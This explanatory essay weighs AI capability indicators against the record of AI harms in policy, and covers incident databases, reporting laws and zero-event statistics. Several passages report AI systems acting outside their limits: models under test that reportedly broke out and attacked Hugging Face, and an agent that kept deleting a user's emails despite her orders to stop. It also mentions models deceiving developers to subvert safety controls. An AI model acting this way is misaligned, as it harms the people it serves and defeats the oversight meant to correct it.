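# AI capability indicators and the record of AI harms: which should have guided policy?

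## The question and the evidence policymakers had

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their day, models that can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Since 2023 governments have argued over whether to regulate the companies that build them. By early 2026 governments had two bodies of evidence, indicators of AI capability and the record of AI harms, which gave very different impressions.

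By early 2026, measures of AI ability had risen steeply. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), published that February, reviewed the science with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It reported that AI systems working on their own could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. During 2025 several developers had also announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Yet nobody had recorded a catastrophe caused by AI, and several governments had shifted their focus from safety to promoting adoption. The question is whether policymakers should have given the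 rising test results more weight than the absence of disasters.

A leading indicator is a measurement that may change before harm occurs, such as the result of a capability test. The harm record is the set of known events in which AI caused or contributed to harm. A quiet record is a harm record with no event of the severe kind in question, even if it contains many lesser harms. Bengio and colleagues describe well-documented uses of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery, as well as its use in cyberattacks by criminal and state-associated groups. An official in early 2026 could therefore correctly claim that no one had used AI to kill thousands of people, but not that AI had done no harm.

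### From Bletchley to the June 2026 order

International policy on frontier AI began in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they said that the abilities of the most advanced models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The signatories were worried about future harm. They had no past disaster to cite, and they said that the models' abilities were hard to predict. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out a company's capability thresholds and the measures it will take at each.

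California came close to going further when its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected in a letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models leading to mass casualties or harmful weapons (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

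The change of tone became clear in 2025. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order that AI companies test their models for safety and share the results with the government before release. In February, Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (*JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes what followed. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That summer, the leaders of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

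A year after Paris, the American delegation took the same position at the summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, protects incumbents and shuts developing countries out. According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the policy think tank IAPS, the summit's declaration left out frontier AI altogether, and the companies' new pledges dealt much less with severe risks than those they made in Seoul.

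In June 2026, the European Union postponed the start of its requirements for "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The requirements cover uses such as credit scoring, so the delay is weak evidence about Europe's view of catastrophic risk. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that officials needed more time to write the standards and guidelines that businesses would have to follow.

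Then Washington partly reversed itself. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic launched Mythos, a model so good at finding ways to break into software that the government came to regard it as a national security risk. By May, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials were discussing government review of new models before release and opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gives agencies 60 days to set up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for early access. Developers who join can let the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*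 (2026) likens the scheme to the Biden-era requirement, except that the earlier one was mandatory. By these accounts, the administration responded to a leading indicator, the model's capabilities, while the record of harms still contained no catastrophe.

The retreat was only partial. In 2025, California enacted a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to disclose their safety frameworks and report incidents, and the EU published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. It is also unclear how much the lack of AI disasters contributed to the retreat. Kraus gives the most weight to the Trump administration's influence, and adds competition with China, industry lobbying and the growing evidence that AI makes money. France had joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election, when it had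 a promising AI company of its own, Mistral, to protect. Kraus does not name a lack of disasters as a cause, but it may still have contributed, since a large AI disaster in 2024 would have made the turn to adoption much harder to defend.

In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His full post, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), relies on evidence about capability. He observed that the leading models scored about the same on standard tests, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were specialising. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, summed up part of the case as a prediction of runaway superintelligence that "hasn't come to pass", which sounds like an appeal to the scarcity of recorded harms, but Sacks did not make that argument.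 His evidence does count against the story in which a single model improves itself and leaves every rival behind. It has little bearing on misuse, because if several companies' models reach a dangerous ability at about the same time, more people can get hold of it.

### The evidence dilemma

All these officials faced what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues write that "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", whereas "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". Elsewhere they add that premature measures may be harmful as well as ineffective. They do not say which risk is greater, and they recommend no policy.

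Acting too early and acting too late both have real drawbacks. Kraus gives a good example of acting too early. A law that requires one round of testing before a large model's release rests on the assumption that training ends when use begins. If later systems keep learning during use, companies could comply fully and the test would still miss important changes after release. Such rules are also hard to remove once companies and regulators have built their routines around them.

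In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that rules that wait for concrete harms will almost certainly come too late, because AI advances faster than governments make policy and new models spread quickly. Kraus adds that AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that governments have no reliable way to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Such an agency and a system of checks could take years to negotiate, and a government that starts after the first disaster will already face the danger during those years.

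### How likely, and what to do about it

Asking whether capability results "outweigh" a record of little harm combines two questions. The first is how probable severe harm is, given all the evidence, and the second is what a government should do, given that probability. People who agree on the first can disagree on the second, and much of the argument about AI policy conflates them.

A smoke alarm shows why they come apart. Suppose a household has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fire that would cost it $300,000. (The figures are invented.) Its expected loss is $300 a year. An alarm that costs $10 a year and cuts the loss by a third saves $100 a year on average, so the household should buy one, even though it will almost certainly have no fire this year. Fireproofing the building at $2,000 a year would be a mistake even if it worked perfectly, because it could never save more than $300.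 The household's belief about fires is the same in both cases. In general, if *p* is the probability of the harm, *L* the size of the loss, *r* the share of that loss which a precaution prevents and *c* what the precaution costs, the precaution pays for itself when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*.

The sum is crude because it treats a loss that ruins the household as no worse than many small losses of the same total, and because nobody knows *p* or *L* for AI with any precision. It is still useful for sorting arguments, and Lofgren's letter contains at least three. Her remark about scientific evidence concerns *p*. She also complained that developers had no standardised tests to confirm that a model might cause critical harm, so the bill's duties might achieve little, which concerns *r*. Her predictions that developers would stop releasing models openly and that companies might leave California concern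 *c*. The scarcity of recorded harms supports only the remark about *p*, and a reader could reject that remark entirely and still oppose the bill for the other reasons.

Newsom very nearly took that position. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with the bill's author that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's design because it selected models by the cost and computation of their training. It could therefore miss smaller models that were just as dangerous while giving the public a false sense of security. Newsom also asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". The message refers to analysing the trajectory of AI systems and their capabilities, so this was a request for better leading indicators, though it can sound like a demand to see harm first. Kratsios's speech in New Delhi, by contrast, was mostly about *c*, though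 the word "speculative" also implies a judgement about *p*.

### Three kinds of policy

How much a government has to rely on *p* depends on what it proposes to do. The least burdensome policies gather information. A government can test models itself, or make developers publish their safety plans and report incidents. California's 2025 law and Trump's June 2026 order are both largely of this kind. Trump expressly ruled out reading the order's model-access section as authority for mandatory licensing. Such policies take staff time and weaken the protection of trade secrets, but they leave companies free to build and release what they like.

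Conditional rules bind only when a trigger is met. Developers' own frameworks contain voluntary versions, which Bengio and colleagues call "if-then commitments." For example, if tests show that a model could give novices meaningful help with a biological or chemical weapon, the developer tightens security, limits what users can do and monitors use in real time. A legislature could write the same structure into law. Until a model meets the trigger, the rule requires little beyond testing. But if the tests miss the dangerous ability, the rule does not take effect.

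Immediate restrictions apply whatever the tests show. In early 2023 the signatories of a prominent open letter called for a pause on training any system more capable than OpenAI's newest model. A pause does all its harm at once, by delaying medicines and reducing business and profits, so it needs a much stronger case about *p* and *L* than a reporting duty does. Senate Bill 1047 is harder to classify. Its duties had a trigger, but it was based on a model's size rather than any dangerous ability, so they would have applied to a large model even if testing showed it was harmless.

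A fair judgment of any of these choices has to rest on the evidence available at the time. In September 2024, Newsom could not have known about the alerts that developers would announce in 2025. By February 2026, Kratsios and everyone else at the New Delhi summit, where the British government presented the *International AI Safety Report*, could have known about them. The incidents of summer 2026 came after all the decisions described above. They can help show whose expectations were more accurate, but an official may have reasoned well and been unlucky, or guessed and been right.

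## What incident records counted and what they missed

By early 2026 officials could consult two large public collections of AI harms. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, an open archive launched in 2020. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers cases automatically from the news. Both depend on published accounts of harm, but their rules about what to include are very different.

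*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The database's editors look for a specific event and count several articles about it as one incident. They leave a case out if the same harm would probably have happened without the AI. The harm can be small. For example, a court filing with invented citations is enough, even if the lawyer later corrects it. Editors record warnings and newly discovered weaknesses separately, as "issues", until a harm or near harm occurs.

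The rule for near harms is narrower than it sounds. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts its power, editors record the event, because something outside the system prevented an injury. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, they usually do not. They also normally exclude errors that never leave testing. (This edition of the guide dates from October 2026, but it keeps the core distinctions of the original.)

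The OECD searches much more widely. Its news supplier processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. An incident is an event in which AI has led directly or indirectly to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The OECD says in one place that this process finds around 10 cases a day and in another that it finds 30.

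These categories can be very broad. The OECD lists job cuts at Barclays as an incident because the bank was using more AI, and a written warning by Anthropic about existential risk as a hazard, although nothing had happened. One event can also produce several entries, since articles published more than four days afterwards are likely to become a separate case. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach has its own entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). It appeared again a month later, together with cases involving Meta and Anthropic, in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

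### The yearly counts

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI publishes the AI Incident Database's totals in its annual AI Index. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from the year before, which implies about 149 for 2023. The *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 for 2025. The database's editors keep adding older cases, so these totals can change after publication.

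No comparable figure exists yet for 2026, but the AI Incident Database's entry numbers give a rough idea. The latest entry at the end of January was number 1361, according to the *AI Incident Roundup* for November to January (Atherton, 2026). By mid-November the database had reached number 1828. Editors had therefore added 467 entries in nine and a half months, though many describe events from earlier years.

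The OECD's numbers are far higher. Its monthly count of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326, so it counted almost as many incidents in an average month as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Most of that gap must come from differences in method. A third source, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, so it is not an independent check on either total.

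Both series rise steeply, but it is hard to say how much of the rise reflects more harm per use of AI, because nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate without knowing how much people use a system. Many more people were using AI, and Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to attract more attention. Editors' interests also affect the counts. While looking into manipulated media around Kosovo's election, an editor of the AI Incident Database decided to work back through older local coverage, which produced a cluster of at least 15 entries. In the *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July, Atherton (2026) warns against reading this cluster as a measure of how often such harms occur. Atherton and McGregor give the same warning about the database as a whole.

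A survey that does not rely on the press shows less growth. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked organisations outside China about their own experience, and the share reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those affected, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Taken together, the evidence suggests that AI harms became more common, but not precisely by how much. It also has little bearing on catastrophes, which hardly affect the totals.

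### Which harms were missing

Before the summer of 2026, nobody had publicly shown that AI had caused mass deaths or a severe failure of power, water or other essential services. Nobody had documented a serious accident in which a model escaped its developer's control, either.

The incident record includes many cases of fraud, sexual imagery and harm to individual users. Of the 148 entries that editors added between May and July 2026, 27 concern scams and impersonation, 12 concern synthetic sexual abuse and 11 involve chatbots in cases of self-harm, delusion or violence. In one of the larger fraud cases, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to take at least $28 million from more than 20,000 victims. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common or severe such harms are.

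### Why the record might be quiet

The simplest explanation for the absence of AI-caused catastrophes from incident records is that none had happened. The evidence for this is good in the case of mass deaths, because an attack or accident that killed hundreds of people would make news almost everywhere, and investigators would look for the cause. A system that scans 150,000 articles a day is unlikely to miss the event itself. How much a few years without such a catastrophe should lower estimates of future risk is a separate, statistical question.

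Events that kill no one are easier to miss. Atherton and McGregor expect their database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and to under-represent harm inside private organisations. They say that a lack of records for a country or sector does not show that it had no incidents. The Kosovo search supports this, since it found a group of cases that had received little or no attention abroad. Those cases were mostly fake political videos, so they show that small harms go unnoticed but are weak evidence that large ones do. The more plausible gap is a serious intrusion or a failure of control inside a company that does not want to discuss it.

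People sometimes notice an event without realizing that AI was involved. Hugging Face detected the July 2026 intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing, according to the public broadcaster KQED. Without that link, the breach might have been taken for ordinary hacking. A possible AI failure can also take years to reach the database. The February 2023 earthquake in Turkey was among the most heavily reported disasters of its year, but editors didn't add an entry on Google's earthquake alerts until mid-2026. The alert system reportedly underestimated the earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

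The hardest case is a US strike on an Iranian primary school on 28 February 2026. Newsweek reported in November that the strike had killed about 120 children and that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The database's entry describes a "purportedly AI-enabled" targeting system as "reportedly implicated", and Palantir, which makes the system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If investigators establish that AI played a decisive part, the record already contained a mass-casualty event when Trump signed the June order. Officials could not have confirmed or ruled out such a role from the public evidence.

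*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) pointed out that there was no concerted American effort to record AI incidents in March 2024. Companies also had little reason to fill the gap themselves. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that a careful written account of how a product hurt someone is what a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain in court. The companies that understand a failure best therefore have the most to lose by documenting it. Many collect bug reports and user complaints instead, without calling them incidents. This argument about incentives does not show that any company has hidden a severe event, but it does mean that silence from companies is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

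Finally, safeguards may have worked. After the inconclusive tests of 2025, several developers released models with extra protections against being used to make biological weapons. If those protections stopped an attack, the public record would look the same as if nobody had tried. The AI Incident Database would normally omit such a case, for the same reason it omits the robot that shuts itself down. Attackers have certainly tried other kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks, but there is no good count of catastrophes prevented. The 2025 protections also cannot explain why 2023 and 2024 were quiet. A simpler explanation for those years is that the models were not yet much use to an attacker.

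### The new reporting duties

Governments began to require incident reports in 2025. One obstacle was that there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident in July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice of July 2025 sets deadlines for developers that sign it. A first report is due within two days if the model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers send these reports to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, so the code does not by itself add to the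 public record.

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the National Law Review, loss of control over a model qualifies if it results in death or bodily injury, and so does any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. A model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls can also qualify, even if no one is injured. Members of the public can file reports too, through a confidential portal run by the office's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. The office must publish anonymised summaries starting in 2027.

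The first prominent test of California's SB 53 went badly. At a legislative hearing in August 2026, an official from the emergency office said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The legal think tank LawAI thought it "far from clear" that the laws of California, New York or Illinois would have required disclosure of the breach.

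New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and so has no results yet. A shorter deadline will not help much if the definition leaves out the events that matter. Newspapers would probably discover a loss of control that killed people even if the developer had no duty to report it. A legal duty adds most where nobody was hurt and only the developer knows what happened, and California's definition covers few such cases. McGregor similarly argues that the EU and California rules reach only the most serious cases, and that governments still lack the means to collect and analyse reports at scale.

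McGregor thinks governments should start with security incidents, where they already have working systems for sharing information about software flaws and companies resist less. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define a wider range of terms, from vulnerabilities to catastrophes, and create a path towards federal reporting.

### Whether small incidents predict large ones

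In 1931 the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that for every major workplace injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. If AI harms followed this pattern, the rise from about 149 incidents in 2023 to 362 in 2025 would be a warning of catastrophe, and a low count would be reassuring. An oil refinery in Texas shows how this reasoning can fail.

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a processing unit when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid spilled into a drum whose stack opened into the air. The vapour caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. BP then commissioned an independent panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

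The panel's January 2007 report distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and its injury rates had improved. Managers took the improvement as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, and the panel found that this had given the company false confidence. The injury figures could be accurate and still mislead, because handrails and careful driving do not prevent a tower from overflowing.

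Other small events at the refinery would have been a much better guide. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents in the years before the explosion, and that the tower's liquid level had run high during most start-ups. These events had the same physical causes as the disaster, and they were far too few to make much difference to an overall injury rate.

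Fraud and fake sexual images are closer to the slips and falls. They do real damage, but a criminal who clones a voice needs none of the skill required to make a pathogen, and a fall in voice-cloning scams would not make a model any easier to control. The rising totals therefore tell a policymaker little about catastrophic risk, and flat totals would have told just as little. (There are partial exceptions. A rise in AI-assisted hacking could well say something about the risk of a severe cyberattack.)

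The AI equivalents of the earlier releases at Texas City are cases in which a system acts outside its instructions or gets past a control, even if nobody is hurt. The database includes a few, such as a February 2026 case in which an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop. Only 11 of the 148 entries from May to July fall into the category that covers AI agents and cyber operations, and some of those concern criminals who used AI as a tool. Many more cases of systems acting outside their instructions or getting past controls probably occur during testing or end when a built-in safeguard catches them, and the database's rules normally exclude both. Those rules make sense for an archive of real-world harm, but they mean that a policymaker looking for early signs of a loss of control would have learned more from developers'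 test results than from the incident counts.

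## What can be inferred from years without a catastrophe

A record without a catastrophe puts an upper limit on the risk, but it does not show that the risk is zero. Doctors have a simple way to calculate that limit for complications they have never seen. In the 1990s, surgeons were publishing series of keyhole operations in which no patient had come to serious harm, and one team called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing the appendix. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) re-examined well-known reports of this kind. No patient in them had died or lost a limb after damage to a major blood vessel, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest series and 12 in 100 in the smallest.

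Their method, the "rule of three", comes from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Suppose each operation has a probability *p* of going disastrously wrong. One patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* patients in a row all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The ceiling is the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

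(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For more than about 30 patients, the solution is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At the conventional 95% confidence level, a surgeon who has done 100 operations in which nothing went wrong can therefore rule out a risk above about 3%, but not a risk of 2%.

Suppose AI catastrophes occur at a constant average rate of *λ* per year, and one catastrophe makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is then *e*^(−*λT*), which falls to 5% when *λ* is about 3/*T*. This value is the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate. An official in early 2026 who counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had slightly more than three years without a catastrophe, so the limit was about one catastrophe a year. An average of one every two years would have been quite compatible with the record. Lowering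 the limit to one a century would have required 300 years without a catastrophe.

This assumes that people notice every event. If they notice only a fraction *q*, the noticed events occur at the rate *qλ*, and the ceiling rises to 3/(*qT*). For mass deaths, *q* is probably close to 1. For serious intrusions that companies prefer not to discuss, it could be much lower. If people learn of only one in five, three years without a known intrusion are consistent with a true rate of up to five a year.

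Officials who add together the ceilings for separate hazards will also overstate the ceiling on the total. Suppose three years pass without a biological attack, a cyberattack on the power grid or a loss of control. Each hazard has a ceiling of one a year, so adding them gives three catastrophes a year. But no catastrophe of any kind has occurred in those three years, so the ceiling on the total is also one a year. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson, 2013) lists this compounding of pessimism among the rule's main shortcomings.

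### How far three quiet years should move an opinion

The rule of three also doesn't show which rates below the ceiling are likely. An official needs Bayesian reasoning to judge that, which means starting from an opinion and adjusting it as evidence arrives. The size of the adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another.

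Suppose a pessimist expects an AI catastrophe every two years on average (*λ* = 0.5) and an optimist expects one a century (*λ* = 0.01). The probability of three years without a catastrophe is 22% at the pessimist's rate and 97% at the optimist's, a likelihood ratio of about 0.23. After three such years, someone who initially found the two views equally credible should substantially lower the probability they give the pessimist's, from 50% to about 19%.

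If the pessimist instead expects a catastrophe every twenty years (*λ* = 0.05), the chance of three quiet years is 86% on the pessimist's view and still 97% on the optimist's. The ratio is about 0.89, so even odds shift only to 47% for the pessimist and 53% for the optimist. Yet the pessimist's rate is five times the optimist's, which makes a precaution against the harm worth five times as much. Separating these two views as well as three years separate the first pair would take about 37 quiet years. By 2026, the quiet record was therefore good evidence against forecasts of frequent disasters but almost no evidence against forecasts of rare ones.

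The starting opinion matters a great deal when the count is zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show this with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients before a scan, causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 people. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no such reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's. That limit is correct given only those 167 patients, but few doctors would expect the new agent to be so much worse.

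Winkler and colleagues therefore begin with an opinion centred on the old agent's risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After 167 uneventful scans, their estimate falls to 0.022%, and they are 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. They also try several standard ways of representing no prior opinion, and the resulting upper limits on the risk range from almost zero to 1.8%. When there are no events to count, even a supposedly neutral starting point largely determines the answer.

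Using the ceiling as a cautious estimate can also backfire. In medical screening, a deliberately high figure for false alarms makes disease look less likely after a positive test. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the family had used the rule-of-three ceiling for the rate of false alarms, they would have put the chance that she was ill at 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the average of the whole range of plausible rates instead, which gave 5.3%.

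Officials assessing AI have no comparable predecessor whose record could inform their initial estimate of the risk. They have to base that estimate on something else, such as capability tests or expert judgement, and three years without a catastrophe will leave it mostly unchanged.

### A risk that may be growing

A long record without a catastrophe can be very strong evidence of low risk if conditions stay the same. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) concluded that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years, and at a higher rate it would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting that long. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that no similar guarantee exists for risks our ancestors did not face, such as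 climate change and nuclear or biological warfare.

AI is newer than any of these, and it is changing faster. If more capable systems are also more dangerous, then the record from 2023 describes a smaller risk than the one officials faced in 2026. Suppose that the event rate doubles every *d* years. Writing *λ*₀ for today's rate and *t* for years from now, the rate at any time is *λ*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). The expected number of catastrophes over the whole past is the area under that curve up to today:

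∫ from −∞ to 0 of *λ*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) d*t* = *λ*₀*d* / ln 2.

The expected number over the next year is

∫ from 0 to 1 of *λ*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) d*t* = (*λ*₀*d* / ln 2) × (2^(1/*d*) − 1).

The coming year's risk divided by the total risk of all previous years is 2^(1/*d*) − 1, where *d* is the number of years risk takes to double. If risk doubles every six months, *d* is 0.5 and the ratio is 3, so the coming year carries three times as much risk as all previous years combined. Each year is then four times as risky as the last, so the past year carried a quarter of the coming year's risk, the year before a sixteenth, and so on, and these fractions add up to a third. If risk doubles every twelve months, the ratio is 1, and the coming year carries as much risk as all previous years combined.

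The table below compares three cases. In each of them the risk so far adds up to 0.1 expected catastrophes. (The figure is invented.)

| How the risk behaves | Chance of a quiet record so far | Chance of a catastrophe next year | Chance in the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant for three years | 90% | 3% | 3% |
| Doubles every twelve months | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Doubles every six months | 90% | 26% | 70% |

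The second column is the same in every row because the chance of a record without a catastrophe depends only on the total risk so far, not on when it arose. Three years without a catastrophe therefore cannot help an official tell which of these cases applies, even though the forecasts for the year after next range from 3% to 70%.

All of this depends on the assumption that risk rises with capability, which the calculation does not test. Six months is close to some measured doubling times for the length of task that AI systems can finish, but nobody has measured a doubling time for catastrophic risk. A model that can work alone for twice as long does not necessarily make an attack twice as likely. The attacker may still lack materials or laboratory skill, and risk could even fall as capability rises if developers add safeguards or defenders use the same models to find weaknesses first.

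The rate could also stay near zero until models gain a particular ability and then jump. In that case, the earlier years should not count towards *T*. If a hazard depended on an ability that models gained only in mid-2025, an official in February 2026 had about eight months of relevant experience, and the rule of three gives a ceiling of 4.5 events a year.

### What engineers learned from failure-free operation

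Software engineers had the same argument decades earlier. A widely quoted requirement for civil aircraft allows fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that tests essentially cannot show that a complex program is that reliable. If an observer begins with no opinion about a program's reliability, and the program has run for some time without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for at least as long again. To give even odds that it will last a billion hours, the observer must first watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

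Applied to AI, the same formula implies a 25% chance of a catastrophe in the year after three years without one. That figure comes almost entirely from the assumption of ignorance, so it is no reason for alarm. But it does show that three years without a catastrophe provide little reassurance on their own.

A favourable opinion at the start helps less than one might expect. In another example, engineers want even odds that a program will run for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, about six weeks. Littlewood and Strigini found that the engineers would need to be almost that confident before testing. In one version, six weeks of flawless testing raises the probability only from 46% to 50%.

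Very wide use can provide evidence that testing cannot. Littlewood and Strigini accept that some complex products have proved extremely reliable, such as the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States, which, before a large outage in January 1990, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But such a record is evidence about a particular product in a particular setting. An engineer who corrects one fault may introduce another, and only a further long run without failures can show that the repair did no harm. AI developers change far more when they replace a model, often after only a few months, and they keep giving models new tools and kinds of work. Some evidence from older models carries over, but nobody has a good way to estimate how much.

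Regulators of other dangerous technologies have had to accept these limits. Aviation authorities gave up on setting a numerical standard for errors in aircraft software and relied on rules of good practice instead. Under British nuclear guidelines, safety-critical software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant had to have other protection. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the writers of the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognise that testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

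Even with self-driving cars, which developers can test by driving them and counting the crashes, a short record without deaths is weak evidence of safety. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long the record would have to be. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Google's fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

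That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. To show that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Crashes of all kinds are easier to study because they are much more common, with 190 reported per 100 million miles driven by people. The same hundred cars could show that they crash no more often than human drivers by driving 1.6 million miles without a crash, which would take a month. People can therefore learn the rate of frequent, minor harms from experience much sooner than the rate of rare, severe ones.

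Kalra and Paddock recommended other kinds of testing, such as simulation, along with pilot schemes and rules that regulators would plan from the start to revise as they learned more. They did not conclude that self-driving cars should stay off the road until the evidence was complete.

### Disasters that would leave nobody to record them

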